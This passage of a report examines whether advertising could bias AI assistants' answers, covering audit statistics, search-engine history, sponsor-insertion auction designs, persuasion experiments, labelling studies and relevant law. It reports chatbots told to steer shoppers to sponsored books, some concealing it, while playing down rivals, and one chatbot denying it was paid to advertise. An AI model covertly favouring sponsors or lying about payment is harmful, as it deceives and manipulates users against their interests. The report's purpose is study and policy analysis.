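Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that name the brand in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the ads had no effect, the test would still report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is called its power.

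In the Northfell example, the brand appears in 10% of answers to accounts without ads and 12% of answers to accounts with ads. The sum in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1056, or 0.1956. Dividing by 0.02² gives 489, and multiplying by 2.8² gives 3,834, so the test needs about 3,800 answers per group.

The number grows fast when the effect is smaller or the brand rarer.

| Difference to detect | Answers needed in each group |
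|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 3% and 3.6% | 13,900 |
| 10% and 10.5% | 57,700 |

A baseline of 3% is realistic for a well-known brand. In the study by Monaco and colleagues, even the most popular fifth of brands appeared in 1.2% to 5.3% of answers on average, depending on the system. Researchers can choose questions that suit a brand better, or combine results for many brands.

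The last row of the table covers the case where most conversations contain no ad from the brand. If an ad raises Northfell's mention rate from 10% to 12% but appears in only a quarter of conversations, the rate across all accounts with ads rises to just 10.5%, and the test needs 15 times as many answers. Choosing questions that reliably bring up the ad would greatly reduce the number of answers needed.

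The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers from one account often aren't. The account's location, for example, may affect all of them. With m answers per account and a correlation of r between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For 50 answers per account and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the 3,800 answers become about 7,600, from 152 accounts in each group.

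Measuring the change from before to after also requires more answers, because each of the four figures in the comparison has its own random error. If the starting rate is 10%, a researcher needs about 7,400 independent answers for each group in each period, or about 29,000 in total, to detect a two-percentage-point difference between the changes in two groups.

All this is feasible. Lurie and colleagues held more than 127,000 conversations, though their 91 accounts would be too few for this design, and SE Ranking collected 50,006 answers in a day. A result of "no effect" would need careful interpretation, because a test built to detect a two-point rise could easily miss a rise of half a point, which might still be worth a lot to a sponsor when a billion people use the assistant.

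### What search engines did after 1998

Even a finding that ads have no effect on ChatGPT's answers today would be weak evidence about its answers in five years. The closest precedent is web search, which has carried ads for more than two decades. In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then Stanford students, described their Google prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

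Brin and Page gave the example of a search for "cellular phone". Their prototype's top result was a study of how phone use distracts drivers, and they thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They worried more about hidden bias than about visible ads. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of their competitors, and this would be very hard to detect. They also observed that people need fewer ads to find what they want when the search engine is better. Altman later said something similar about Google.

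Some early search engines sold places in their results. Brin and Page mentioned reports that OpenText sold companies the top position for particular searches. GoTo.com, which opened in 1998, ranked websites by how much advertisers bid and displayed the bids. Others charged companies to include their pages in the index, as Yahoo did until 2009.

Google, the most successful ad-funded search engine, instead kept ads apart from its unpaid results when it began selling text ads in 2000. When the company went public in 2004, its founders promised that it did not accept payment for those results or for inclusion in them. No public evidence shows that Google has since sold places in its main unpaid results, so it seems to have kept its word on the narrow point that answer independence covers.

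Google changed the rest of the page a great deal, showing more ads above the unpaid results and making the ads look more like those results. In 2012 it turned its free product search in the United States into Google Shopping, where merchants had to pay to be listed, and it brought back free listings only in 2020. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rivals'. This was self-promotion rather than advertiser bias, but it shows that a search company can tilt its results to make money without advertisers paying for better placement.

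The people running Google's search engine also felt the kind of pressure that critics expect ads to put on ChatGPT. Emails released in the American government's antitrust case show that Ben Gomes, then head of Google's search, complained in 2019 that his team was becoming too involved with ads. Google has denied that advertising affects the ranking of unpaid results. As with complaints from inside newspapers, Gomes's complaint is better evidence that there was pressure than that it changed the results.

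Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, described ChatGPT's first ads as "harmless enough" and close to the way Google launched its own 25 years earlier, but he expected them to become far more sophisticated. He pointed out that OpenAI, alongside its promises, kept the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying, and within eight months it had introduced several. If ChatGPT follows Google, OpenAI may keep its promise about answers while ads take up more of the screen and free shopping services start to charge. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant writes its own text, and a change of emphasis there is harder to see than a moved link in a search engine's list of other people's pages.

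### Auctions that put sponsors into the text

Researchers have designed auctions that would remove the separation between ads and answers, though Qiu and Mei found no documented live product that used one. The designs show what an operator could build if it gave up the promise to keep the two apart.

One of the clearest examples is in *LERA*, by Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Their auction chooses a sponsor before the model writes its answer, then gives the model the sponsor's description to work into the text. For the earlier question about a tent for a wet week in Wales, it would choose among the same three bidders.

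1. **Keywords.** A language model reduces the question to a few words about what the user wants, such as "waterproof tent, wind, rain".
2. **Shortlist.** The system compares these words with each sponsor's description, using embeddings, and multiplies the similarity by the bid. It keeps only the highest scores, here the top two.
3. **Judgement.** The language model reads the question and the shortlisted descriptions and estimates how suitable each sponsor is. It can also choose to insert no ad. The estimates add up to 1.
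4. **Winner.** The system multiplies each estimate by the bid, counting "no ad" as a bid of 1, and picks the highest score.
5. **Answer.** The model writes its reply from a prompt that contains the question and the winner's description. If "no ad" wins, the prompt contains only the question.

| | Bid | Similarity | Shortlist score | Model's estimate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfell | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
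| Bargain Barn | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fellside Camping | $3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | – | – |
| No ad | 1 | – | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Northfell wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. To make the shortlist, it had to match Fellside's 1.8, which required a bid of 1.8 ÷ 0.8, or $2.25. To win the final round, it had to match Bargain Barn's 0.5, which required only 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about $0.83. It therefore pays the larger amount, $2.25 per click. As in ChatGPT's second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't set its price.

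The "no ad" option gives the user limited protection, because a sponsor can outbid it. Suppose the model rates the answer at 0.8 without an ad and at 0.1 with either of the two sponsors. Bargain Barn's $5 bid scores 0.5 and loses. If it bids $9, it scores 0.9 and gets into the answer, even though the model still rates its fit at only 0.1.

Sun and colleagues tested how well the system picks a suitable sponsor, using 100 advertisers that a language model had invented. Matching by embeddings alone was right in at most 63% of cases. A small language model that judged all the advertisers was right in 73%, and larger models did better. The auction can therefore make ads more relevant, but a relevant sponsor isn't necessarily the one an unpaid answer would have recommended.

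The final prompt determines how well the ad blends in. For another auction, *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to answer in exactly three sentences, focus on the question, keep the advertising light and name the winning advertiser once. The model must also connect the ad with the answer "very naturally" instead of adding it at the end, so readers would have no separate block of text to discount.

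Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, go further and let sponsors influence every token as the model writes it. A model normally gives each possible next token a probability. In their system, each sponsor reports how valuable each continuation would be to it, and the system shifts the probabilities accordingly:

new probability ∝ ordinary probability × e^(v/β)

Here v is the value the sponsor reports, and β controls how closely the text must stay to what the model would have written without ads. A smaller β gives the money more influence. Suppose the model has written "I would take the", and treat each brand name as one token. Without ads, the probability that "Northfell" comes next is 20%. Northfell reports a value of 1 for its own name and 0 for everything else. The name's probability then rises to 40% if β is 1, and to 65% if β is 0.5.

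With several sponsors, the system blends their shifted probabilities. Sponsors that value the answer more start with more weight, and the weights change after each token depending on which sponsors' preferences the text has followed so far. Liu and colleagues have tested this only in simulations, where revenue increased and answer quality, by their measures, stayed high.

In this system, the operator chooses how much to favour advertisers. The operator could also measure that bias unusually easily, because every calculation starts from the probability without ads. At that one token, with β at 1, the payment raises Northfell's probability by 20 percentage points. An outsider would see only the finished sentence, and would need thousands of answers to estimate the effect that the operator could read from its own records.

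## Whether people notice paid influence, and whether labels help

An operator that slants its answers risks its reputation only if somebody notices. The invented Harbour Post, for example, printed the damaging story about its advertiser because it expected that 4% of its readers would otherwise find out and cancel. Experiments suggest that few people notice when a chatbot steers them towards a sponsor. A "Sponsored" label, the usual remedy, makes more people aware of the steering but has had less effect on what they choose.

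### Choosing a book with a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. The researchers preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Participants searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40 in price, and picked one to receive after the study. The researchers' software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing freely would pick one about 20% of the time.

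Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. In the four chat versions, each person talked to one of five models, picked at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | Put them at the top of the results, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
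| Chat with placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Instructed the model to steer people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion and a label | Added a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | Instructed the model to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format made little difference by itself. When the chatbot merely showed sponsored books first, people chose them 4.4 percentage points more often than with search, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products when its operator tells it to. OpenAI promises not to tell ChatGPT to do this.

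All five models were about equally persuasive. Claude Opus 4.5 had been much less willing than other models to sell people an expensive flight, but the instruction here was stronger and the sponsored books cost the shopper nothing extra.

The models rarely contradicted the catalogue, but they often made flattering claims that it couldn't confirm. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others and linked it to the reader's stated tastes. They also added warnings about the other books or described them in a flat line or two. These two ways of playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than any form of praise did. The researchers didn't vary them separately, so the link may not be causal. Still, a shopper who checked only the claims about the recommended book would have missed much of the slant.

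### Who noticed, and what they did once they knew

After choosing, participants said whether the shop had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. With open persuasion, 22.3% noticed a bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the score of 17.9%. The score is low mainly because most people suspected nothing, since those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

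When the persuasion was concealed, 14.6% of people noticed a bias. Judging by the scores for the two placement versions, roughly one person in ten suspected a bias there too, so concealed persuasion made people only slightly more suspicious. But this was a single shopping session, and someone who uses an assistant every day has more chances to notice a pattern, or more time to start trusting the assistant.

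A detection rate of 22% could still worry an operator. If a fifth of the people who noticed stopped using the service, it would lose more than 4% of its users, about the same loss that led the Harbour Post to print its story.

Participants could also take $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points in the chat with placement, and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search version. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had influenced them.

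Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction. However, about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost seven, so many can't have cared much which book they picked. People may be harder to steer when they are spending their own money on a laptop or a pension. The books also came from readers' lists of the best of the past two decades, so a reader who took a sponsored one probably lost little. The researchers couldn't supply the e-books and paid their price in cash instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.

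The label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This leaves open whether labels help, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, and the groups with and without the label took part about two weeks apart. But even a 12-point fall would have left the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

Hiding the persuasion reduced the sponsors' sales more than labelling it did, because the models had to tone down their sales talk to hide it. An operator that wanted sales would therefore have done better here with an openly sponsored chatbot.

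The detection score of 35.1% with labels looks surprisingly low. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Anyone who saw the labels but considered the shop unbiased also scored zero, so the score may understate how many people noticed the labels.

### Ads in everyday answers, news and search

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), published in its final version in December 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, tested ads in more ordinary conversations. The chatbot looked like ChatGPT, and 179 people used it for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, without knowing the study was about advertising. About a third got normal answers, a third got answers with products worked into the text, and a third got the same kind of ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

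About half of the people in the labelled group didn't notice the link, and only three or four clicked on it. Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy, which was reasonable, since assistants do favour famous brands without payment. Two of the researchers advise people to be more suspicious of little-known brands, in Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*. That may help with a small sponsor, but not with one as familiar as Booking.com.

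When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated its answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than its ad-free answers. Some mistook the links to sponsors for sources. Ratings were lower when the ads had labels. Each group had only about 30 people per model, so these differences are uncertain. But if they are real, an operator that picked the version with the highest user ratings would pick unlabelled ads.

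About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no, so asking an assistant about its sponsors is not a reliable check.

Readers also struggle to recognise native advertising in the news. Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, showed 242 adults a news page with a labelled paid article, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. More people recognised it when the label used a plain word such as "advertising" or "sponsored", and when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the article instead of at the top. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, note that some publishers use fine print or low-contrast labels because native ads work better on readers who don't recognise them.

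Search ads, which have their own place on the page, are easier to spot, but many people still don't recognise them. Truth in Advertising cites a 2012 survey in which nearly half of online searchers couldn't tell the ads at the top from the ordinary results. The studies asked different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

### A warning that reduced persuasion

A more detailed warning worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, supposedly on behalf of a campaign. A control group saw no notice, a second group saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

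| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had no meaningful effect, probably because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98% or 99% knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Seeing the instructions halved the shift. It also made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it, so disclosure can damage a sponsor's reputation as well as its sales.

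The book buyers were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products, but the warning had no clear effect on their choices. One possible reason for the difference is that the British participants read the actual instructions, including the order to conceal. Another is that people already have opinions about public policy, but not about a novel they have never heard of. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

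A similar notice in a camping shop might read: "This assistant has instructions to recommend Northfell's tents and to play down the others." Few operators would volunteer that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a company can write a misleading disclosure, so they argue for binding, auditable disclosures. Such a notice would also give people a reason to ask for the cheapest suitable product. When Maier and colleagues tried that request with flights, it removed most of the sponsor's advantage.

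### Where readers prefer an ad

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. The sample was small, and ChatGPT didn't yet carry ads at the time.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took actual answers from 258 conversations and asked people to choose between pairs of versions that differed only in where the ad appeared. They used these choices to calculate a preference score for each of the four ad positions. The scores add up to 1, so 0.25 is average.

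| Position of the ad | With a label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Early in the answer | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Late in the answer | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| After the answer | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Leaving ties aside, the scores also predict that people will prefer a labelled ad placed after the answer to one placed late in the answer about 59% of the time (0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.25)).

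When ads were labelled, people most preferred them after the answer and said they were most likely to click on them there. This is ChatGPT's standard arrangement, so keeping ads separate from answers may also suit its users and advertisers best. When ads were unlabelled, people preferred them late in the answer, but said they would be more likely to click on them after it.

Users tended to prefer positions where the ad was harder to notice, so an operator that relied on their preferences could end up making its ads harder to recognise. AI models aren't a good substitute for asking people, because even the most consistent model reversed about a quarter of its judgements when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

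### Software that looks for ads

Software might detect ads that people miss. Heineking and colleagues trained several detectors on answers from AI search engines, some of which contained ads that language models had inserted. They generated ads in new styles, as advertisers trying to get past an ad blocker might. The best detector found at least 98.8% of the ads in every style. But an ad blocker would ideally run on the user's phone or laptop, and the simpler detectors that suit such devices did much worse. One found 91% of the ads in the original style, but only 43% of the subtle ones written by newer models.

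The best detector wrongly flagged only about 10 of the 4,316 answers without ads. False alarms would still matter if ads were rarer than in the test, where they appeared in 31% of answers. If 1,000 of 100,000 real answers contained an ad, the detector would find about 990 of them. It would also flag about 220 answers without ads, so nearly one flag in five would be wrong.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers made each ad by adding a short promotion to an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. A detector trained on these examples learns to find promotional passages, so it would probably miss cases where the model left out a rival or added an extra warning about a competitor's product, like the warnings in the book experiment. It's also impossible to tell from the text whether anyone paid.

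### What the law requires of a sponsored sentence

Suppose someone asks an assistant about tents for a wet week in Wales, and Northfell has paid for the answer to include the sentence "Northfell's tent is the safest choice."

American law bans deceptive business practices. In a guide to native advertising, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff explain that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. An ad that looks like independent advice can be deceptive even if every claim in it is true. The guide supplements a 2015 policy statement, in which the FTC said that promotional messages should be identifiable as advertising.

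In one example from the guide, which resembles the tent sentence, an online magazine publishes an unpaid article about 20 beautiful holiday destinations, and a resort pays to add its own photo as the twenty-first. The magazine doesn't have to label the link to the article on its main page, but it probably has to label the photo clearly. A video game needs no label when its characters wear a sponsor's sunglasses, because players are unlikely to care why the designers chose that brand, whereas someone who asks for advice about a tent has more reason to care.

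FTC staff also wrote to search engines in 2002 and 2013. The 2013 letters went to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry*. In a covering letter, Engle (2013), an FTC official, told the specialised companies to separate ads clearly from unpaid results or otherwise make clear that payment partly determined the results. TechRadar's *FTC to search engines* reports that the guidance covers voice assistants and applies "regardless of the precise form that search takes now or in the future".

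In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' outputs. The proposal targets ideological distortion, not advertising. But Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that deliberately steering answers away from what users reasonably expect could count as deception whatever the company's motive. This reasoning seems to cover a model that secretly favours sponsors. A company could avoid the problem with a clear notice, though Spencer Fane, another law firm, says that burying it in the terms of service would not be enough.

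The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans some practices without requiring proof that they changed anyone's decision. One is paid promotion in editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear. Another, since 2022, is providing search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so the ban could cover a chatbot's list of tents.

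It is less certain that a chatbot's reply counts as search results or editorial content. If it doesn't, the directive's general rule against hiding commercial intent could still apply, but a regulator would have to show that hiding it was likely to affect the average consumer's decision.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a separate transparency rule, took effect in August 2026. It requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. This kind of notice made no difference in the British experiment.

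| Rule | What it would probably require for the tent sentence |
|---|---|
| FTC guide to native advertising | A clear and prominent label on the sentence itself |
| FTC letters to search engines | A visible separation from the unpaid answer, or a statement that payment influenced the answer |
| FTC proposal of July 2026 | A prominent notice that the assistant puts sponsors ahead of the user's request |
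| EU rules on paid ranking and promotion | Clear disclosure of the payment |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Only a notice that the user is talking to an AI system |

A small "Sponsored" link that half of users overlook would be hard to defend as clear and prominent. In the book experiment, labels hardly changed what people bought, so a company might argue that the missing information wasn't important to them. But some participants gave up their book once they learned how the chatbot had influenced them.

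OpenAI has promised that advertising won't influence its answers. If those answers favoured sponsors, the promise could also be used against the company, because a false marketing claim can itself count as deception under American law.

Labels are much less useful when the slant comes from an omission. If the assistant leaves out Bargain Barn's cheaper tent, the answer contains no sponsored sentence to label. If training on clicks has made the model more likely to encourage buying in general, no sponsor has paid for a higher ranking, so the EU's rule on paid ranking would hardly apply. The reasoning in the FTC's proposal fits better, because it concerns the goal a company steers its model towards. The FTC can also compel a company to hand over its system prompts and training records, so it could find a bias that users and detection software would both miss.

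## Where a newsroom and an assistant differ

The FTC could demand an assistant's system prompt, but a newspaper has no equivalent document, because its coverage comes from many separate decisions by reporters and editors. Differences like this limit how far the evidence about the press applies to assistants.

| | Newsroom | Assistant | Advertiser bias in the assistant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
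| Who decides | Many journalists, story by story | One model and its settings | Likelier to affect every answer | Inference from controlled tests |
| Largest advertiser | Sometimes over a tenth of revenue | About 5% to 7% of ads | Less likely for any one sponsor | Ad counts; effect on answers inferred |
| Sponsor's return | Hard to trace to an article | Counted by click or sale | Likelier | Inference |
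| What people want | Mostly news | Often a recommendation | Likelier | Inference from press studies |
| Who sees the text | All readers see the same page | Each user gets a private answer | Harder to see | Methods that auditors had to use |
| Later study | Public archives | No public archive | Harder to see | Methods that auditors had to use |
| Rival sources | Several papers in some towns | Usually one assistant per task | Likelier | Recall study and user surveys; effect inferred |
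| Testing | Nobody can rerun past coverage | Anyone can repeat a question | Less likely, if someone tests and acts | Inference from controlled tests |

Much of this is inference because nobody has measured how these differences affect a live assistant.

### One model instead of many journalists

A newspaper usually needs several people to cooperate to slant its coverage of a company. Any of them can refuse, or complain in public as Peter Oborne did about the *Daily Telegraph*. An operator needs only one line in a system prompt to slant an assistant's answers, and one line was enough to sway most models in the flight experiments.

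Training can make a model less likely to favour advertisers, somewhat as professional norms do for journalists. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested the payday lenders, although it had the same instructions as the other models. But an operator whose model doesn't promote its advertisers enough can switch to another the same day, and a publisher can't replace a newsroom that quickly.

Assistants lack the personal ties with advertisers that can bias small newspapers. No contract can enforce a deal to keep quiet about a recall, so the newspaper and the advertiser have to trust each other. Beattie and colleagues include this difficulty in their model. They expect it to be smallest between small papers and local car dealers, who are likely to know each other, and their data fit that expectation. A dealer who buys ChatGPT ads through a web page has no editor to get to know. Assistants therefore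 probably do fewer small favours for familiar advertisers, but any bias in the model or its instructions can reach every user at once.

### How much one advertiser matters

Several companies estimate who advertises on ChatGPT by collecting the ads that users or test accounts see. The table uses figures from AI Ad Economy's *More than 1,400 Brands Have Tested ChatGPT Ads Since Launch*, PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* and Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*.

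| Period in 2026 | Largest advertiser | Share of ads shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of ads, February | Best Buy | 28.3% | AI Ad Economy |
| 10 February to 24 May | Best Buy | 2.43% | AI Ad Economy |
| Around June | Monday.com | 5.05% | PYMNTS |
| 22 July to 19 August | SoFi | 7.1% | Evertune |

The top five advertisers had nearly 17% of the ads in the June figures and about 25% in Evertune's. Evertune sells ChatGPT ad campaigns and asked about only five industries, so its percentages would differ with other questions. All these figures measure ads shown, not money spent. Still, since the first week, the largest single advertiser's share has been well below the 18.65% of revenue that the Memphis *Commercial Appeal* got from General Motors, and OpenAI also has income from subscriptions.

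Estimates of the number of advertisers vary much more. Rijo (2026), in *Adthena*, reports that the tracking company Adthena counted 7,306 advertisers in the week of 9 July and 12,075 by the end of August. The research firm Sensor Tower counted only about 1,200 in the United States for August, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads pass 1bn run rate as financial services spend triples*, while OpenAI said it had tens of thousands worldwide. The counts cover different places and periods, and Sensor Tower warns that its own may be inaccurate. A sponsor's power to threaten, though, depends more on the share of income it provides than on the number of other advertisers.

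The effect of losing one advertiser also depends on how many others bid on the same question. PPC Land's *Adthena counts 7,378 ChatGPT advertisers as placements grow 97x in a quarter* reports that at most 23 advertisers competed on a single prompt. With 23 bidders, losing one would hardly change the price. But most prompts with 20 or more bidders named several rival companies, and a vaguer question may attract far fewer.

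Ad spending is more concentrated by industry than by company. Financial companies' share of American spending on ChatGPT ads rose from 2% in April to 13% in August, by Sensor Tower's estimate, and four of the ten biggest spenders in August were financial companies. SoFi had 32% of the finance ads in Evertune's sample. For comparison, *Money* got 15% of its ad revenue from fund companies and seems to have favoured them, while two newspapers that got less than 4% showed no clear effect. The comparison is loose, because "financial companies" includes more than fund companies. Still, it suggests that OpenAI has little reason to fear any one sponsor but could come to depend on an industry such as lending. If it did, an assistant might become too encouraging about loans in general, the kind of bias that Germano and Meier's model predicts for the press.

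### Sales that the operator can count

A newspaper can't tell whether a softer story about a carmaker sold any cars. OpenAI has much better information about sales, because advertisers can install software that reports purchases on their websites to the company. In August, OpenAI described these tools as important for measuring and improving campaigns. According to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, the company doesn't share conversations with advertisers, so they see only their results. OpenAI, however, could compare the conversations with the sales and work out which kinds of answer sell best.

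Nothing published suggests that OpenAI uses the data this way, and doing so would break its promise of answer independence. The risk is greater than at a newspaper only because the operator would know what it could gain.

An AI company could gain considerably by selling places in its assistant's answers, because a sponsor would probably pay much more to be in the answer than below it. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that users click on 0.5% of ChatGPT's ads. A thousand ads therefore produce about five clicks, worth at most $15 to $25 at the starting bids that OpenAI recommends. The same article reports that users visited a brand recommended by AI two to four times as often as a rival, though some of them would have visited it anyway, since assistants tend to recommend famous brands.

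Users also often ask an assistant for a recommendation, which newspaper readers rarely do. In the press, advertising affected recommendations more than the wording of news. ChatGPT's ads are most common in shopping conversations. Evertune found ads in 72% of responses to questions containing phrases such as "where to buy", but in about 13% of responses to questions about a product's qualities, such as which car is the most comfortable.

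Ads may also appear after the assistant has influenced the user's choice. PYMNTS reports that in early June the leading advertisers' ads typically appeared between the 14th and 22nd turn of a conversation, compared with the seventh or eighth three weeks earlier. By then, users had often compared options and drawn up a shortlist. A slant in the assistant's earlier answers could determine which products were on it.

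Sponsors have less to gain from answers to questions about the news. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that more than half of the ads in ChatGPT's news and politics conversations were unrelated to the topic, so most of those sponsors would have no interest in what the answer said. Relatively few people would be affected, too, since Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 13% of American adults said they used chatbots to get news.

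### Private answers and no archive

The recall study was possible because every reader of a newspaper saw the same pages, and those pages were archived. Beattie and colleagues searched NewsLibrary, a database of newspaper articles, for recall stories going back to 2000, and bought advertising spending figures from Kantar Media, which tracks them. This let them study decisions editors had made 15 years earlier, without any newspaper's cooperation.

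Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for ChatGPT. There is no public archive of what it told people about a product last March, and the model that gave those answers may no longer be available. The researchers in the audit that Communicate described had to create accounts and ask the questions themselves, so their record covers only the questions they thought to ask, from the day they started.

Companies that lose out are also less likely to notice when an assistant is responsible. If a newspaper's buying guide leaves out Bargain Barn's tents, Bargain Barn can read the guide and complain, but it can't read an assistant's private answers to users. A user could publish a screenshot of one answer, but that would prove little because the assistant might name Bargain Barn the next time somebody asks.

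These differences mainly make bias harder to see. They may also make it somewhat more likely, because an operator has less to fear from bias that nobody can document, but no study has tested this.

### How many people rely on one assistant

Advertisers had no measurable effect on coverage of recalls in areas with three or more newspapers, probably because readers could find a story elsewhere if one paper left it out. Assistants also have competitors, but people who use one assistant don't necessarily consult another.

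Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Google's Gemini for 25%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task, and the rest used the same one for everything.

Other figures depend heavily on what researchers count. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, reports that about 20% of people who use AI apps use at least two, so about 80% use one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 17.6% of users used just one assistant, but its 170 active users were unusually keen on technology. Zou's sample is much larger, and she weighted it to match American AI users.

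Even her 43% probably overstates how many people would catch a slanted answer. Someone who writes code with Claude and shops with ChatGPT uses two assistants but gets only one opinion on which tent to buy. None of these studies measured how often people ask two assistants the same question.

Most users do have another source they can check. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google. A search would often reveal a cheaper rival or a recall, but users would need a reason to look, and search results carry ads too. The market for assistants is also concentrated. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps early this year.

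Zou's survey also gives operators a reason to be careful. She had people choose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price, privacy and whether the answers contained sponsored content, and she estimates from their choices that users would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers. That is about $78 a year, compared with the roughly $1 per weekly user that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in. People tend to pay less in reality than in surveys, and Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. But even a tenth of her figure would exceed the ad income, so an operator that openly sold places in its answers could lose more than it gained, while one that hid the bias wouldn't face that loss until somebody exposed it.

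### Testing and correcting an assistant

Anyone can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times, which is the best protection that assistants offer and newspapers don't. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiments using AI agents, a method they say reduces weeks of work to hours. A researcher who doubts the recall study can reanalyse its data, but can't make 115 newspapers cover the same recalls again without the ads.

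Operators can also correct an assistant quickly. If the bias comes from a line in the system prompt, deleting the line changes every answer from then on. A newsroom habit is much harder to remove. For example, the magazine reporters who favoured fund companies with senior people available to quote weren't following a rule that an editor could delete.

If an assistant favours an advertiser because of a line in its prompt, the operator can delete that line quickly. The operator can also restore it just as quickly, so a test that finds no bias one week is weak evidence about the next. If the bias comes from training, the operator has to retrain the model or return to an older one. Neither fix reaches people who have already acted on a bad answer. A newspaper can print a correction for much the same readers, whereas an operator would have to search its records for the affected conversations and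 contact the users.

Operators do not have to publish their own tests, so easy testing makes bias less likely only if somebody tests regularly and the operator acts on the results.

### A carmaker with a safety recall

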